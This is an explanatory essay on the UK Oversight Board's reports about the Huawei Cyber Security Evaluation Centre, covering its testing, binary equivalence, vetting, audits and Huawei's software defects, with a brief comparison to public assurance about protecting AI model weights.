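# The UK Oversight Board's public reports on Huawei's security, and whether a similar board could report on AI model weights

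## What were the Huawei evaluation centre and its Oversight Board?

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Its staff searched for security flaws in the equipment that Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, sold to British phone and broadband companies. Huawei owned and funded the centre, including staff salaries. But the staff were UK nationals who needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services, and on security matters they worked to the requirements of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

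In early 2014 the government set up an Oversight Board for the centre. Its chair was at first a senior GCHQ official and, from 2016, the chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a new part of GCHQ. A Huawei executive was deputy chair. Each year the Board wrote a report for the National Security Adviser, the prime minister's most senior official on security, and the government published seven between 2015 and 2021. The reports were unusual because an intelligence agency and a company it was wary of were jointly telling the public how well the risk from that company's products was being controlled.

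### How Huawei got into BT's network

In 2003 BT, which ran large parts of the UK's telecoms infrastructure, invited bids for a £10 billion rebuild called the 21st Century Network. BT planned to carry all its traffic, including landline calls, over fibre instead of copper. It told government officials that Huawei wanted some of the work. Much of what the public knows about the next few years comes from a critical 2013 report, *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure*, by the Intelligence and Security Committee, the group of parliamentarians who oversee Britain's intelligence agencies.

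The Cabinet Office first told the Committee that officials had seen no legal way to keep Huawei out. It later admitted that officials had known of one, a power of direction in the Telecommunications Act 1984, but had thought the consequences of using it too serious. They feared diplomatic and trade trouble, and BT could have claimed hundreds of millions of pounds in compensation. So in 2004 the government's Intelligence and Security Co-ordinator wrote to BT that the choice was a commercial one for BT to make. In March 2005 another government body recommended that operators, the companies that run telecoms networks, should not use an untrusted supplier's equipment. BT gave Huawei the contract that December.

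No minister heard about the security concerns until January 2006, when the Home Secretary was asked to let officials help BT monitor Huawei's work. The Trade and Industry Secretary had discussed the contract with BT, but only as a competition matter, and officials did not take the chance to raise security with her. The UK Government later agreed, in its *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee's Report of Session 2013-14* (2013), that ministers should have known.

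The worry was mostly theoretical. Ren Zhengfei, who founded Huawei in 1987, was a former officer of the People's Liberation Army, and British intelligence regarded China as a main source of state-sponsored hacking. Huawei strenuously denied any direct link to the Chinese government or military. In 2008 the Security Service told the Intelligence and Security Committee that the Chinese state might, in theory, exploit weaknesses in Huawei equipment to get into BT's network, and the government's Joint Intelligence Committee had warned that such an attack would be very hard to detect. The weaknesses did not have to be deliberate, since an honest programming mistake in a router also gives attackers a way in, whether or not they are Chinese.

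### The 2010 arrangements

For the first few years BT managed the risk itself, with GCHQ's help. That was no longer enough once other operators began to buy from Huawei. In February 2010 the government raised its concerns with Huawei's UK company and proposed a testing centre, and HCSEC opened nine months later. The UK Government says the centre came five years after the BT contract because it was meant to give the other operators the kind of protection that BT already had.

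HCSEC operated under a written agreement between the government and Huawei. It remained part of Huawei, but its primary obligation was to give GCHQ assurance about security risks, and it was to have considerable operational independence from Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen. Assurance here means justified confidence that a risk is being managed, which someone who has examined the evidence gives to someone who has not.

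The centre's aims were modest. Officials told the Intelligence and Security Committee that its main job was to check software and hardware updates before operators installed them, because they thought malicious code was most likely to be hidden there, and to sample new products at random. The Cabinet Office said the aim was to reduce the risk of Huawei equipment to roughly that of equipment from other large suppliers, including American ones. GCHQ had said from the outset that nobody could read more than a million lines of code and be sure of having found everything. The centre was also only one of four safeguards. The others were network designs that limited what Huawei equipment could reach, contract terms between Huawei and the operators, and GCHQ's own technical work. Operators did not have to use the centre, and only three of the five that bought from Huawei did.

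Huawei's reasons for agreeing seem to have been commercial. Australia excluded the company from its National Broadband Network, a committee of the US House of Representatives published a scathing assessment of it in 2012, and a good record in Britain was something it could show other governments. Even so, Huawei was slow to cooperate. It had never before released both its product code and its platform code (the common software that its products run on) outside China. HCSEC only began to receive the platform code in March 2012, so for more than a year it could not test fully. GCHQ admitted that the delay had been a major problem.

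### The Committee's objection and the Adviser's review

The Committee's members had assumed that Huawei paid for HCSEC and GCHQ ran it. When they looked into the centre and learned that its staff were Huawei employees, they wrote in June 2013 that a self-policing arrangement was "highly unlikely either to provide, or to be seen to be providing" the assurance the country needed. They doubted both that the centre would do the job and that others would trust it to. These are separate problems, because a laboratory might do excellent work that helps its owner's engineers and still provide no public assurance, since nobody else is convinced by it.

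GCHQ defended staffing the centre with Huawei employees on the grounds that it trusted the director, a former GCHQ deputy director, who alone controlled the budget, hiring and staff pay. It also argued that, as employees, the staff could see Huawei's internal database of defects, which outsiders almost never could, and could push the company's engineers to improve, which contractors had failed to do elsewhere. The Intelligence and Security Committee was unconvinced, pointing out that better engineering does not protect against flaws inserted on purpose. GCHQ was also comparing Huawei employees with outside contractors, although the Committee had proposed using GCHQ's own staff.

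The Committee therefore recommended that the centre's staff become GCHQ employees. If that proved impossible, it said that, at a minimum, GCHQ should formally check and audit the centre's work and the government should help choose its staff. It also asked the National Security Adviser to review the centre urgently, and in July the government agreed.

Kim Darroch, then the Adviser, finished the review in December. The UK Government published a four-page executive summary, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). Darroch accepted that the employment arrangement appeared to create conflicts of interest but concluded that it should stay. Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers whose components and code were in its products, and these would have hindered staff from outside the company. Taxpayers might also have faced commercial liability if GCHQ had placed itself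 between Huawei and its customers. This is a better argument than those GCHQ had given the Committee, because it applies to GCHQ's own employees as much as to contractors. Darroch also reported that Huawei's cooperation appeared exemplary after "some initial teething problems", and that every vulnerability found so far could be explained as a genuine design weakness or coding error. Readers outside government could not check either statement, because the summary gives very little of the evidence.

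The government rejected the Committee's first choice but gave it something close to its second. GCHQ, which until then could only veto candidates through vetting, would now lead the appointment of HCSEC's senior managers and chair the selection panel. Darroch's other main recommendation was to create an Oversight Board, and the Board's terms of reference describe it as the implementation of "recommendation two" of his review.

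### What the Board was for

*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* (2015) includes those terms in an appendix. The Board had to ensure that HCSEC was competent and independent of Huawei's headquarters, and to tell the National Security Adviser how well it met both requirements. The Board was not to get involved in the centre's day-to-day operations.

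The Board could consider HCSEC's assessment only of Huawei products that UK operators had installed or contracted to install and that were relevant to national security. It could not consider equipment for other countries or Huawei's commercial relationship with its customers. HCSEC's basic research was also out of scope, because GCHQ directed that research itself.

Each year the Board commissioned a management audit of HCSEC's independence from Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen and a GCHQ review of HCSEC's technical competence. It also set HCSEC four standing objectives: to cover a range of UK deployments, to be open and responsive to the government and operators, to keep improving its technical capability, and to help Huawei's own developers improve their security.

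The Board worked by consensus, but if members disagreed, GCHQ, as chair, had the right to make the final decision. Huawei could therefore argue against a finding but not block it. By 2021, however, it could block changes to the Board's terms. The version in the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) required every member's written confirmation for any amendment, a requirement absent from the 2015 version.

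The Board's terms did not require it to report to the public. It had to report each year to the Adviser, who would copy the report to the National Security Council, the committee of senior ministers that deals with security, and send a summary of the key points to the chair of the Intelligence and Security Committee. Each report would be classified according to its contents, and the Adviser decided who else saw it. The government therefore chose each year whether to publish, and a later Adviser could have chosen differently. Still, the Board planned for a public audience from its first year, when it discussed what it could most usefully report to Parliament and, through Parliament, to the public.

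Information was meant to pass from HCSEC's analysts to the Board, then to the Adviser, and then to ministers, Parliament and "ultimately the general public". At each step, the recipient relied on someone who knew more. A member of the public reading one of these reports was at least three steps from anyone who had looked at Huawei's code.

### Who sat on it

The Board had eleven members in its first year. Six came from government:

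- the chair, Ciaran Martin, who was GCHQ's director general for cyber security
- GCHQ's technical director
- the director and deputy director of the Cabinet Office's cyber security office
- one official each from the Home Office and the business department

Three board members came from Huawei: Ryan Ding, an executive director of the parent company, who was deputy chair; an executive director of Huawei UK; and the managing director of HCSEC. BT and Vodafone supplied one executive each. These two sat as individual industry experts, not as representatives of their employers, and had to leave the discussion if a commercial conflict came up.

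The balance of seats shifted a little over time. On the list that the HCSEC Oversight Board published in 2021, the government had five of the eleven seats and Huawei had four, having gained one for its UK communications director. Lindy Cameron of the NCSC was chair by then, and Ding was still deputy. The shift probably changed nothing in practice because GCHQ held the final decision, so the number of seats is a poor guide to who controlled the Board.

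The count above puts the managing director of HCSEC with Huawei because Huawei employed him. The first holder of the post had spent 40 years at GCHQ. His successor came from Microsoft. Two GCHQ officials and one Huawei executive interviewed him in GCHQ's London office, and Huawei then ratified the choice in Shenzhen. It isn't obvious whether the managing director was on Huawei's side or the government's, and the arrangement depended on leaving that unresolved.

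### Judging the centre, judging the company

The Board's formal role was to assess HCSEC, and it had no mandate to assess Huawei. A competent, independent laboratory should therefore be rated well even if the products it examines are bad.

The reports covered Huawei's engineering anyway, because it limited what HCSEC could know. If HCSEC's analysts found nothing wrong in a product's source code, that was good news about BT's network only if the program running there had been built from the same code. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) explained that Huawei's developers could not reliably build the same program twice from the same code, and that headquarters had been sending HCSEC only a subset of the code. HCSEC's analysts could not make up for these problems, however skilled they were, so the Board could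 give only limited assurance while the problems lasted. The terms of reference had also allowed for this coverage from the start, since GCHQ's yearly technical review was to cover the "strategic effects" of the quality and security of Huawei's products.

The change shows in how the Board worded its conclusions. In 2015 it found that HCSEC had "fulfilled its obligations in respect of the provision of assurance" that any risks to national security had been sufficiently mitigated. The sentence is hard to parse because it judges the centre's work and also implies that the risks are under control. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2016* (2016) has the same wording, and so does the official summary of the third report, the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017). In 2018 the Board stated the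 two conclusions separately. It found that HCSEC had fulfilled its obligations in the technical work that the NCSC required of it, but said the Board could provide "only limited assurance" that all the risks had been sufficiently mitigated.

A smaller change in the Board's wording suggests the same thing. In 2015 and 2016 the Board described the Adviser's task as assuring the public "that the risks are being well managed", but by 2018 it had replaced "that" with "as to whether".

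### What "limited assurance" meant

Auditors also use the phrase "limited assurance", but with a different meaning. ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking things other than company accounts, defines two levels of assurance. For "limited assurance", the lower level, the auditor does less work than for "reasonable assurance" and says only that nothing has come to light to suggest a problem. An accountant therefore reads the phrase as a mildly positive result from a fairly light check.

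When the Board said it could give only "limited assurance", it meant almost the reverse of what the term means in an ISAE 3000 audit, where the auditor does less work and gathers less evidence. The Board had a great deal of evidence, which had lowered its confidence, and the effort behind its findings had if anything grown. The two meanings are easy to confuse because the accountancy firm Ernst & Young carried out the Board's yearly management audit under ISAE 3000. The HCSEC Oversight Board's 2021 summary gave that audit's conclusions in terms of *reasonable* assurance, but they concerned the controls that kept HCSEC independent of headquarters, not the security of Huawei's products. The 2018 and 2019 reports could therefore each contain a reassuring audit even though the Board was far from reassured.

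The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) was worded a little more strongly still. The Board now doubted whether the risks could be sufficiently mitigated "long-term", where a year earlier it had doubted only whether they had been so far. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) came out late, which the Board put down to the pandemic and the work of analysing US sanctions on Huawei.

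| Report | Published | Period | What it reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCSEC Oversight Board, first | March 2015 | 2014–15 | HCSEC met its obligation to provide assurance that risks were sufficiently mitigated |
| HCSEC Oversight Board, second | May 2016 | 2015–16 | Same conclusion |
| HCSEC Oversight Board, third | July 2017 | 2016–17 | Same conclusion |
| HCSEC Oversight Board, fourth | July 2018 | 2017–18 | Only limited assurance that all risks had been sufficiently mitigated |
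| HCSEC Oversight Board, fifth | March 2019 | 2018 | Only limited assurance that all risks could be sufficiently mitigated long-term; no material progress on the previous year's problems |
| HCSEC Oversight Board, sixth | September 2020 | 2019 | HCSEC had come under US trade sanctions in May 2019, a point that the HCSEC Oversight Board repeated in 2021 |
| HCSEC Oversight Board, seventh | June 2021 | 2020 | HCSEC effective and independent; individual problems largely on track, but no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software engineering and security |

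The Board found no overall improvement in Huawei's engineering during 2020, so the absence of the phrase "limited assurance" from the summary of its 2021 report does not indicate a recovery. By then the government had decided to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks, and the Board expected new legislation to deal with many of the risks it had been describing.

A similar difficulty arises with an AI system's model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. People outside the company have an interest in knowing whether a thief could get at the weights, but they cannot inspect the defences, and a description detailed enough to let them check would also help the thief. Equipment makers have a partial answer for ordinary software flaws. The Intelligence and Security Committee noted that Cisco, an American manufacturer,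 publishes the flaws in its products with enough detail for customers to fix them but too little for an attacker to build on. That works because Cisco's customers have something to fix, whereas someone reading about the protection of model weights only wants to know whether to believe the developer. Like readers of the Huawei reports, they depend on the word of whoever was allowed inside.

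## How was Huawei's equipment tested, and who checked the testers?

About 40 people worked at HCSEC, and the products they had to examine contained far more code than they could read. Their findings therefore depended heavily on which products they chose and whether Huawei sent them the right code.

### From the yearly plan to the report

Before an operator could install a new Huawei 5G base station, the equipment on a mast that connects phones to the network, the product needed a place in HCSEC's programme for the year. The operators, the NCSC and HCSEC drew up that programme together and ranked products by risk. The HCSEC Oversight Board explained in 2018 that they did this jointly partly so that no single operator could dominate the programme for commercial reasons. The NCSC's technical director, or its technical director for telecommunications, then signed off the programme on the Board's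 behalf. HCSEC could propose changes during the year, and in 2019 it adjusted the programme because operators had changed their installation dates.

Huawei's headquarters has no role in this account of the process, which matters because a company that picks which of its products to test can pick the good ones. But in 2021 the HCSEC Oversight Board disclosed that a "contractual matter", connected with uncertainty about a new telecoms security law, had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to test. The Board did not say whose contract it was or which products it affected. It stated four times in one report that the NCSC must be able to choose freely, and added that Huawei "understands" this position, which is weaker than saying Huawei agreed.

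Once the base station was in the plan, HCSEC asked Huawei for the source code, due within 30 days, and the hardware, due within 12 weeks. British government security teams checked that the building where it kept the code and equipment was secure enough for HCSEC's sensitive work, and Huawei's headquarters checked that the building was safe for the company's source code. By November 2018 HCSEC had moved into new premises, where it could keep model versions of several operators' networks running at once. The Board expected this to save much of the time HCSEC had spent taking down one test network and building the next.

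HCSEC could then examine the base station alone, in a product evaluation, or as part of an operator's whole deployment, in a solution evaluation. Solution evaluations looked at Huawei's products connected as the operator meant to use them. They can reveal problems that product evaluations miss, for instance if a product is safe only when another part of the network shields it. The four solution evaluations that HCSEC finished in 2019 covered early 5G radio equipment, a fixed broadband network and the core of a 4G network.

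The HCSEC Oversight Board and the NCSC could also order one-off reports, usually to check whether Huawei had fixed a problem. The Board counted eight of these in 2019, but its breakdown adds up to eleven, so presumably some reports fell under more than one heading.

The analysts relied heavily on software that scanned all of a product's code, and they developed much of this software themselves. The Board said they could not have analysed Huawei's equipment effectively without it. This was surely the right approach for a small team, but a scanner finds the kinds of mistake its makers thought of, so it is better at catching ordinary programming errors than flaws that someone has carefully disguised.

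When analysts found a problem, they judged how serious it was, both in itself and given where the equipment was used in British networks. HCSEC then reported it to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei, normally at the same time.

HCSEC's evaluations gave operators information about risks, and the operators decided what to do about them. HCSEC could not stop an operator from installing anything, and the HCSEC Oversight Board had no power over purchases. In 2018 the Board described an operator that had gone ahead with a Huawei system for handling text messages despite issues with its evaluation. The operator had expected to upgrade to a version that HCSEC could evaluate but had not yet done so.

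### How much HCSEC tested

| Year | Product evaluations | Solution evaluations completed | Staff at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | 3 | One post short of plan |
| 2018 | 39 | 3 | 38 |
| 2019 | 42 | 4 | 39 |
| 2020 | 24 | 5 | 39 |

The HCSEC Oversight Board credited the rise up to 2019 to better tools and the new building. HCSEC completed more evaluations in 2019 than the year before, even though six people resigned and staff numbers fell to 34 at one point. The drop in 2020 was due to the pandemic, since staff could do the core work only inside the secure premises. Three of the 24 product evaluations that year were also trials of a new process and report format.

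These figures work out to roughly one product evaluation a year for each HCSEC employee, managers included, on top of the centre's other work. The Board did not publish how long an evaluation took or how much of a product's code the analysts read themselves, so the counts are weak evidence of how thorough the evaluations were.

The NCSC wanted HCSEC to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years. In 2019 the HCSEC Oversight Board said that HCSEC was meeting this aim "on average", so some products may have waited longer. A year later it said without qualification that HCSEC was meeting the aim. In 2021 it said only that the evaluations had covered "a reasonable cross section" of the equipment in use.

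Outsiders could not check any of this, because the 2018 and 2019 reports do not give the number of relevant products. HCSEC completed 81 product evaluations in 2018 and 2019 together, so if it evaluated every relevant product in those two years, there were at most 81.

Some products also came in several versions. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported that Britain's four mobile operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station in 2019, and that HCSEC had to analyse each one because their code differed so much. Huawei said all five came from one global product line, but the NCSC had seen no evidence of this, so HCSEC could not rely on other countries' tests.

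### Binary equivalence

Suppose HCSEC's analysts have read the base station's source code, the human-readable text that programmers write, and found nothing wrong with it. The base station does not run this code directly. A compiler first translates it into a binary, a long string of numbers that the machine can execute. The analysts read source code that Huawei had sent to Banbury, while the operators installed binaries that Huawei had compiled in China. Binary equivalence is proof that the installed binaries match the source code the analysts read.

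Here is a small invented example. Part of the source code amounts to the instruction "if the password is wrong, refuse access".

1. Huawei gives HCSEC the complete source code, along with the tools and settings that it used to compile it.
2. HCSEC compiles the code itself and gets a binary of 10,000 bytes.
3. HCSEC compares this, byte by byte, with the binary that Huawei released to operators.
4. If the two differ in 20 bytes, and those bytes record the date and time of compilation, the difference is harmless. The binaries are equivalent even though they are not identical.
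5. If Huawei's binary instead has 60 extra bytes, which mean "but if the password is *letmein*, allow access", then nothing in the source code can account for them. HCSEC now knows that British networks are running something its analysts have never read.

Without the comparison in step 3, the analysts could review the source code flawlessly and never learn about the 60 extra bytes. Those bytes might not be malicious, since a developer could have compiled last month's version of a file, but the problem for assurance would be the same. The HCSEC Oversight Board wrote in 2019 that "end-to-end assurance" was impossible without proof that the source code had produced the binary.

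The method works only if HCSEC has all of the source code and if compiling the same code twice gives the same result. Some compilers may arrange the pieces of a program differently each time, so two builds of the same code can differ in thousands of places, which makes the 60 suspicious bytes hard to find. Huawei's products met neither condition for years. HCSEC first tried to show binary equivalence in 2011 and by the end of 2019 had managed it for eight product builds.

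Because the work was slow, the Board reassigned most of the task of making builds repeatable to Huawei's own developers, while HCSEC continued to verify the result. This was sensible because HCSEC did not have to trust the developers as long as it ran the final comparison itself. HCSEC also had to repeat the comparison for each new version, so the NCSC wanted equivalence to be a routine result of Huawei's software development rather than a special project for Britain.

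A perfect match is not evidence that the code is good. The two binaries would still match if the source code contained the *letmein* instruction, or if a careless programmer had written code that accepts a blank password. The Board wrote in the same report that the link from source to binary "in no way confers" assurance about engineering quality or security. Binary equivalence makes HCSEC's other findings relevant to the network, but someone still has to read the code to find its flaws.

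HCSEC needed Huawei's compiling tools to reproduce Huawei's binaries. If the compiler secretly inserted the 60 bytes, it would do so in Banbury as well as in China, and the comparison would show no difference. Analysts can reduce this risk by examining the tools as well as the code, and the NCSC expected HCSEC to examine both.

### Vetting

The first check on HCSEC's staff was Developed Vetting, the clearance that the British government requires for frequent, uncontrolled access to classified information. The NCSC sponsored the applications. Clearance typically took six months, and new recruits worked under escort until they were cleared.

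HCSEC turned away a significant number of applicants early because they were unlikely to get clearance. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported that three people HCSEC had already hired failed vetting in 2017 and had to leave. One more failed in 2018, and nobody failed in the next two years. Three failures in a year is a lot for a centre of this size, and all four people had spent time inside it before they failed. The Board thought the risk was small because they had been supervised.

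Vetting checks whether a person is likely to betray secrets, for example because of their loyalties or because someone could put pressure on them. It therefore addressed the worry that someone at HCSEC might be secretly working for China or might pass on unfixed flaws. It could not show whether the person was good at finding flaws. It also wasn't designed to deal with ordinary pressure from an employer, since a completely loyal analyst can still lack a budget or wait months for hardware that the employer is slow to send. Vetting also shrank the pool of recruits, because few people in Britain had the technical skills and could get clearance, and the Board regularly described hiring as difficult.

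### The technical competence review

Each year GCHQ, and later the NCSC, reviewed whether HCSEC's staff were competent and whether its methods were appropriate and complete. The reviewers were always very positive. They called HCSEC's expertise "world-class" in each of the four reports from 2018 to 2021.

Their main evidence was that HCSEC kept finding flaws. This counts for something, because a weak or compliant laboratory would have found few flaws in products that had so many. But it doesn't show how much HCSEC missed, which is the more worrying question. One could estimate that by planting known flaws in a product and counting how many the analysts catch, or by having a second team repeat an evaluation without seeing the first team's results. The published summaries of the reviews mention neither method.

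The number of flaws found is also a poor measure because it depends on both the product and the tester. HCSEC reported many more flaws in 2019 than in 2018. The NCSC attributed the increase to HCSEC's growing effectiveness and to some specific, badly written components, and said it did not show that Huawei's products had got worse. The NCSC was best placed to know and may well be right, but someone with only the counts could not tell whether the testing had improved or the products had got worse.

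A dispute with Huawei, which owned HCSEC, gave stronger evidence of HCSEC's competence and showed that it was willing to criticise its owner. In 2016, at the NCSC's request, HCSEC wrote a report on disorder in how Huawei built its software. Huawei rejected the findings. By 2019, after further work by HCSEC and the NCSC, the HCSEC Oversight Board said the problems were clearly real and ran across the company's product lines.

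The NCSC also did some testing itself. In June 2018, the Board met at Huawei's site in Shanghai, and NCSC staff stayed on for a technical session where Huawei's presenters explained how the company was supposed to manage the third-party software in its products. The NCSC then picked one widely used component, the security library OpenSSL, and had queries run on Huawei's live development database to see which versions developers were allowed to use. Because the NCSC chose the component on the spot, Huawei had less chance to prepare a flattering answer. The results did not match the process Huawei had described, and so independently supported what HCSEC had been saying about the company's engineering.

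The review was independent of Huawei but not of the NCSC. The NCSC signed off HCSEC's programme, led the appointment of its senior managers and directed its basic research. Reviewers who found fault with HCSEC's methods would have been criticising choices that their own organisation had approved.

### The management audit

As the remaining check, Ernst & Young audited each year, under ISAE 3000, whether Huawei's headquarters interfered with HCSEC. The government paid for the audit, and the auditors had security clearance. In 2014, GCHQ invited three firms to consider the work and asked them to recommend a standard and a method. Huawei had some say in choosing the auditor, because the Board's terms required its chair and its Huawei deputy chair to agree on the choice.

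The audit covered:

- budgets and finance
- staffing
- purchasing
- planning of the evaluation programme
- cooperation from the rest of Huawei
- the reporting of results

In each area, the auditors asked whether HCSEC had working controls against undue influence. For the 2017 and 2018 audits, they held what the Board called a rehearsal in November and the full audit in December. The rehearsal probably led to tidier records, but HCSEC also knew from it what the auditors would look at.

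The Board agreed to leave several things out of the audit. The auditors did not judge whether Huawei should own the centre that tested its products, how good the testing was, or how skilled the staff were. They took the annual budget that Huawei and HCSEC had agreed as given, so they could find that Huawei had blocked spending within the budget but not that the budget was too small. They also did not examine who could enter the building or get into HCSEC's computer systems. That is an odd omission from an audit of independence, since headquarters could use secret access to the analysts' files to learn what they had found. Government security teams had assessed the building, but the Board's published account describes no yearly check on access to the computers.

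| Year audited | Late deliveries by Huawei | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 4 hardware requests | No record that the NCSC had approved the test plan, for the second year running; gaps in budget records |
| 2018 | Some, number not given | No regular written review of progress; a few incomplete purchasing records |
| 2019 | 5 of 30 hardware requests, 3 of 27 software requests | Huawei received three reports before the NCSC or the operators; one staff record wrongly showed probation as over |
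| 2020 | 6 of 9 hardware requests | Letter of authority had lapsed; three staff lacked clearance; most monthly progress reviews missing |

Most of these are failures of record-keeping, and some were not Huawei's fault. Approval of the test plan was supposed to keep Huawei from choosing its own tests, and the NCSC was partly to blame when that approval was missing. The NCSC changed its procedure, and the auditors found the approval on file the next year. The pandemic had delayed clearance for the three staff who lacked it in 2020, and the HCSEC Oversight Board said that none of them had access to sensitive data.

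The three reports that reached Huawei early were a more direct breach, since HCSEC was supposed to tell everyone at once. HCSEC had rated all the flaws in them as low impact. It then changed its software so that staff could not produce a report for Huawei until one existed for the NCSC and the operators. The audit had caught a small failure and led to a fix that made a bigger one less likely.

Late deliveries, however, appeared in four audits in a row. In 2017 HCSEC told the auditors that the 12-week limit for hardware was "aspirational" and that its plans allowed for delays. The auditors suggested setting a firm date for each request and complaining to senior managers if Huawei missed it. Two years later eight deliveries were late, and one of them held up a scheduled evaluation until HCSEC's managing director stepped in. In 2020 two thirds of hardware deliveries were late. The Board said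 that this had not affected HCSEC's work, and nine requests in a pandemic year are too few to show a trend. But slow delivery of code had kept HCSEC from testing fully in its first years, so delays were known to obstruct the centre, whether or not Huawei intended it, and an unenforced time limit gave little protection against them.

Ernst & Young's most revealing finding was that Huawei had not replaced an expired Letter of Authority. HCSEC's managing director needed this letter to run the centre's finances, staffing and purchasing, and it had expired on 20 December 2020. By June 2021 the Board reported that Huawei had put this right, though it did not say when, or how HCSEC had operated in the meantime. The Board was satisfied that the lapse had not affected HCSEC's independence during 2020, but only eleven days of the gap fell in that year.

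Nothing suggests that Huawei let the letter lapse on purpose, but the episode shows that HCSEC's independence depended on permission that its owner granted and had to keep renewing. The Board's terms even define the scope of the audit by referring to a letter of authorisation from Huawei's headquarters, apparently the same one.

The Board concluded year after year that the audit gave "important, external reassurance" about HCSEC's independence. That was reasonable for interference that leaves a trace in paperwork, such as a blocked hire or a missed deadline. Under their terms, the auditors also had to check whether Huawei had provided code on time. An auditor can see from the records that a package of source code arrived within 30 days, but not that files are missing from it. Headquarters was apparently still sending HCSEC only part of the code during Ernst & Young's first audits.

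## What defects did the reports describe?

In 2018 HCSEC told British operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in Huawei's products. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) listed the main types. Some equipment had default passwords, some used weak encryption, and some would fail if it received a badly formed message. Code that handles messages from the public side of the network also had overflows. An overflow happens when a message is longer than the space a program has set aside for it, and the excess overwrites whatever comes next in memory. A skilled attacker can sometimes use this to make the machine run commands they choose.

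The Board wrote that many of the vulnerabilities had a high impact, but it did not break the figure down by severity or compare it with other manufacturers. A sceptical blog post, The Shape of Code's *The 2019 Huawei cyber security evaluation report*, pointed out both omissions and called the figure meaningless, since it could cover one minor vulnerability and several hundred spelling mistakes. That goes too far, given what the Board wrote about impact. The figure is good evidence that Huawei's products had many serious flaws, though it does not show that they had more than Cisco's.

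The Board's low confidence came mainly from how Huawei wrote, assembled and maintained its software. Patching one vulnerability doesn't help with the next if the company's methods keep producing them, or if the company can't tell which of its products contain the faulty code. Between 2018 and 2021 Huawei became fairly good at fixing the specific problems HCSEC pointed out, but the NCSC never saw convincing evidence that the company's methods had changed.

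### Builds that Huawei could not repeat

HCSEC could not show binary equivalence while Huawei was sending it incomplete source code and was unable to repeat its own builds. The Board had raised both problems in its 2017 report, a year before it reduced its assurance.

According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018), Huawei supplied the missing code by sending all the packages again, three months ahead of a December 2017 deadline. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced, so the old packages had probably all been incomplete. The cause seems to have been mundane. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), a delivery team at headquarters had been extracting only the code for features that British operators had bought.

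Repeatable builds took much longer. The NCSC and HCSEC had Huawei's developers examine four products from different parts of the company, and they found the same problem in all four. After much work, the developers could repeatedly build one of them, a "broadband head end", which sits at the operator's end of customers' broadband lines. In 2018 the HCSEC Oversight Board expected builds of the other three to be repeatable within months, and those of every Huawei product in Britain by mid-2020.

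This timetable slipped almost at once. By early 2019 no operator had been able to install the repeatable broadband version, because it depended on versions of other software that British networks didn't have. Huawei had released binaries for the other three products, but HCSEC had not finished checking them. The HCSEC Oversight Board traced the problem in every case to Huawei's build process, the chain of tools and steps that turns source code into a finished program. HCSEC and the NCSC agreed that Huawei would do better to redesign the process from scratch, and the Board wondered whether the binary equivalence work was worth continuing.

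The work continued, and HCSEC had verified eight builds by the end of 2019. Huawei promised to deliver binary equivalence from December 2020 for official releases of all the network products it sold in Britain. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) again gave a figure of eight builds, but did not make clear whether these were new.

Repeatable builds matter even if no outsider inspects the code, because when somebody finds a flaw in one build, the manufacturer needs to know which other builds contain it. The HCSEC Oversight Board said in 2019 that it was hard to be confident that Huawei's normal process would carry a fix from one build to another. Two operators with apparently similar equipment could therefore have different flaws.

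### Poor configuration management

Configuration management means keeping track of every file, tool and setting that goes into a product, so that the company knows exactly what it has shipped. The NCSC's predecessor at GCHQ first demanded this of Huawei in 2010, and Huawei invested in it. But when the HCSEC Oversight Board asked HCSEC in 2018 why builds kept producing unexpected results, HCSEC's analysts found disorder at every stage.

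Huawei compiled its software on virtual machines, which are simulated computers that a developer can create fresh for each job. Huawei's were not fresh, and many held the remains of earlier builds and source code that was sometimes unrelated to the product. A stray file like this can end up in a finished product by accident. Developers had also installed the same tools several times, and many tools were long out of support. Some compilers gave a different result each time, or changed their output depending on the machine's settings.

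The source code was also disorganised. HCSEC found several copies of the same component in one product, and copies with the same version number that differed significantly. Some components went back to an older version when the product moved to a newer one. If release 5 of a router's software contained a repaired component and release 6 contained the previous year's copy, an operator who installed release 6 would reintroduce the vulnerability.

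The NCSC concluded that there was "no end-to-end integrity" in Huawei's products, and it had limited confidence that the company could know what was in any given build. The NCSC wanted to trace each binary back to the code and the people who wrote it. Otherwise, an investigator who found something suspicious in a product would struggle to tell a mistake from sabotage.

Operators also worried about consistency. Huawei tested some builds in the exact configuration an operator planned to use, which made them more reliable in that configuration. But the Board thought this might hide faults that would appear if somebody changed the settings or attacked the equipment.

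By the end of 2019 Huawei had simplified and greatly improved the build process for some of its British products. The HCSEC Oversight Board welcomed this but had no evidence of a change across the company. Huawei was still releasing patches so large that they rewrote a significant part of a product, which is one reason HCSEC had to examine the same 5G base station five times.

### An operating system nearing the end of support

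In September 2017, NCSC staff visiting Shenzhen to discuss source code and builds found another problem. Many circuit boards in Huawei's equipment relied on an old operating system from another company, which the HCSEC Oversight Board never named. The supplier would end its normal support in 2020, but Huawei had promised to support many of the products for longer. Flaws found after 2020 might therefore go unrepaired in equipment that operators were still using. The Board noted that Huawei had not spotted the problem itself.

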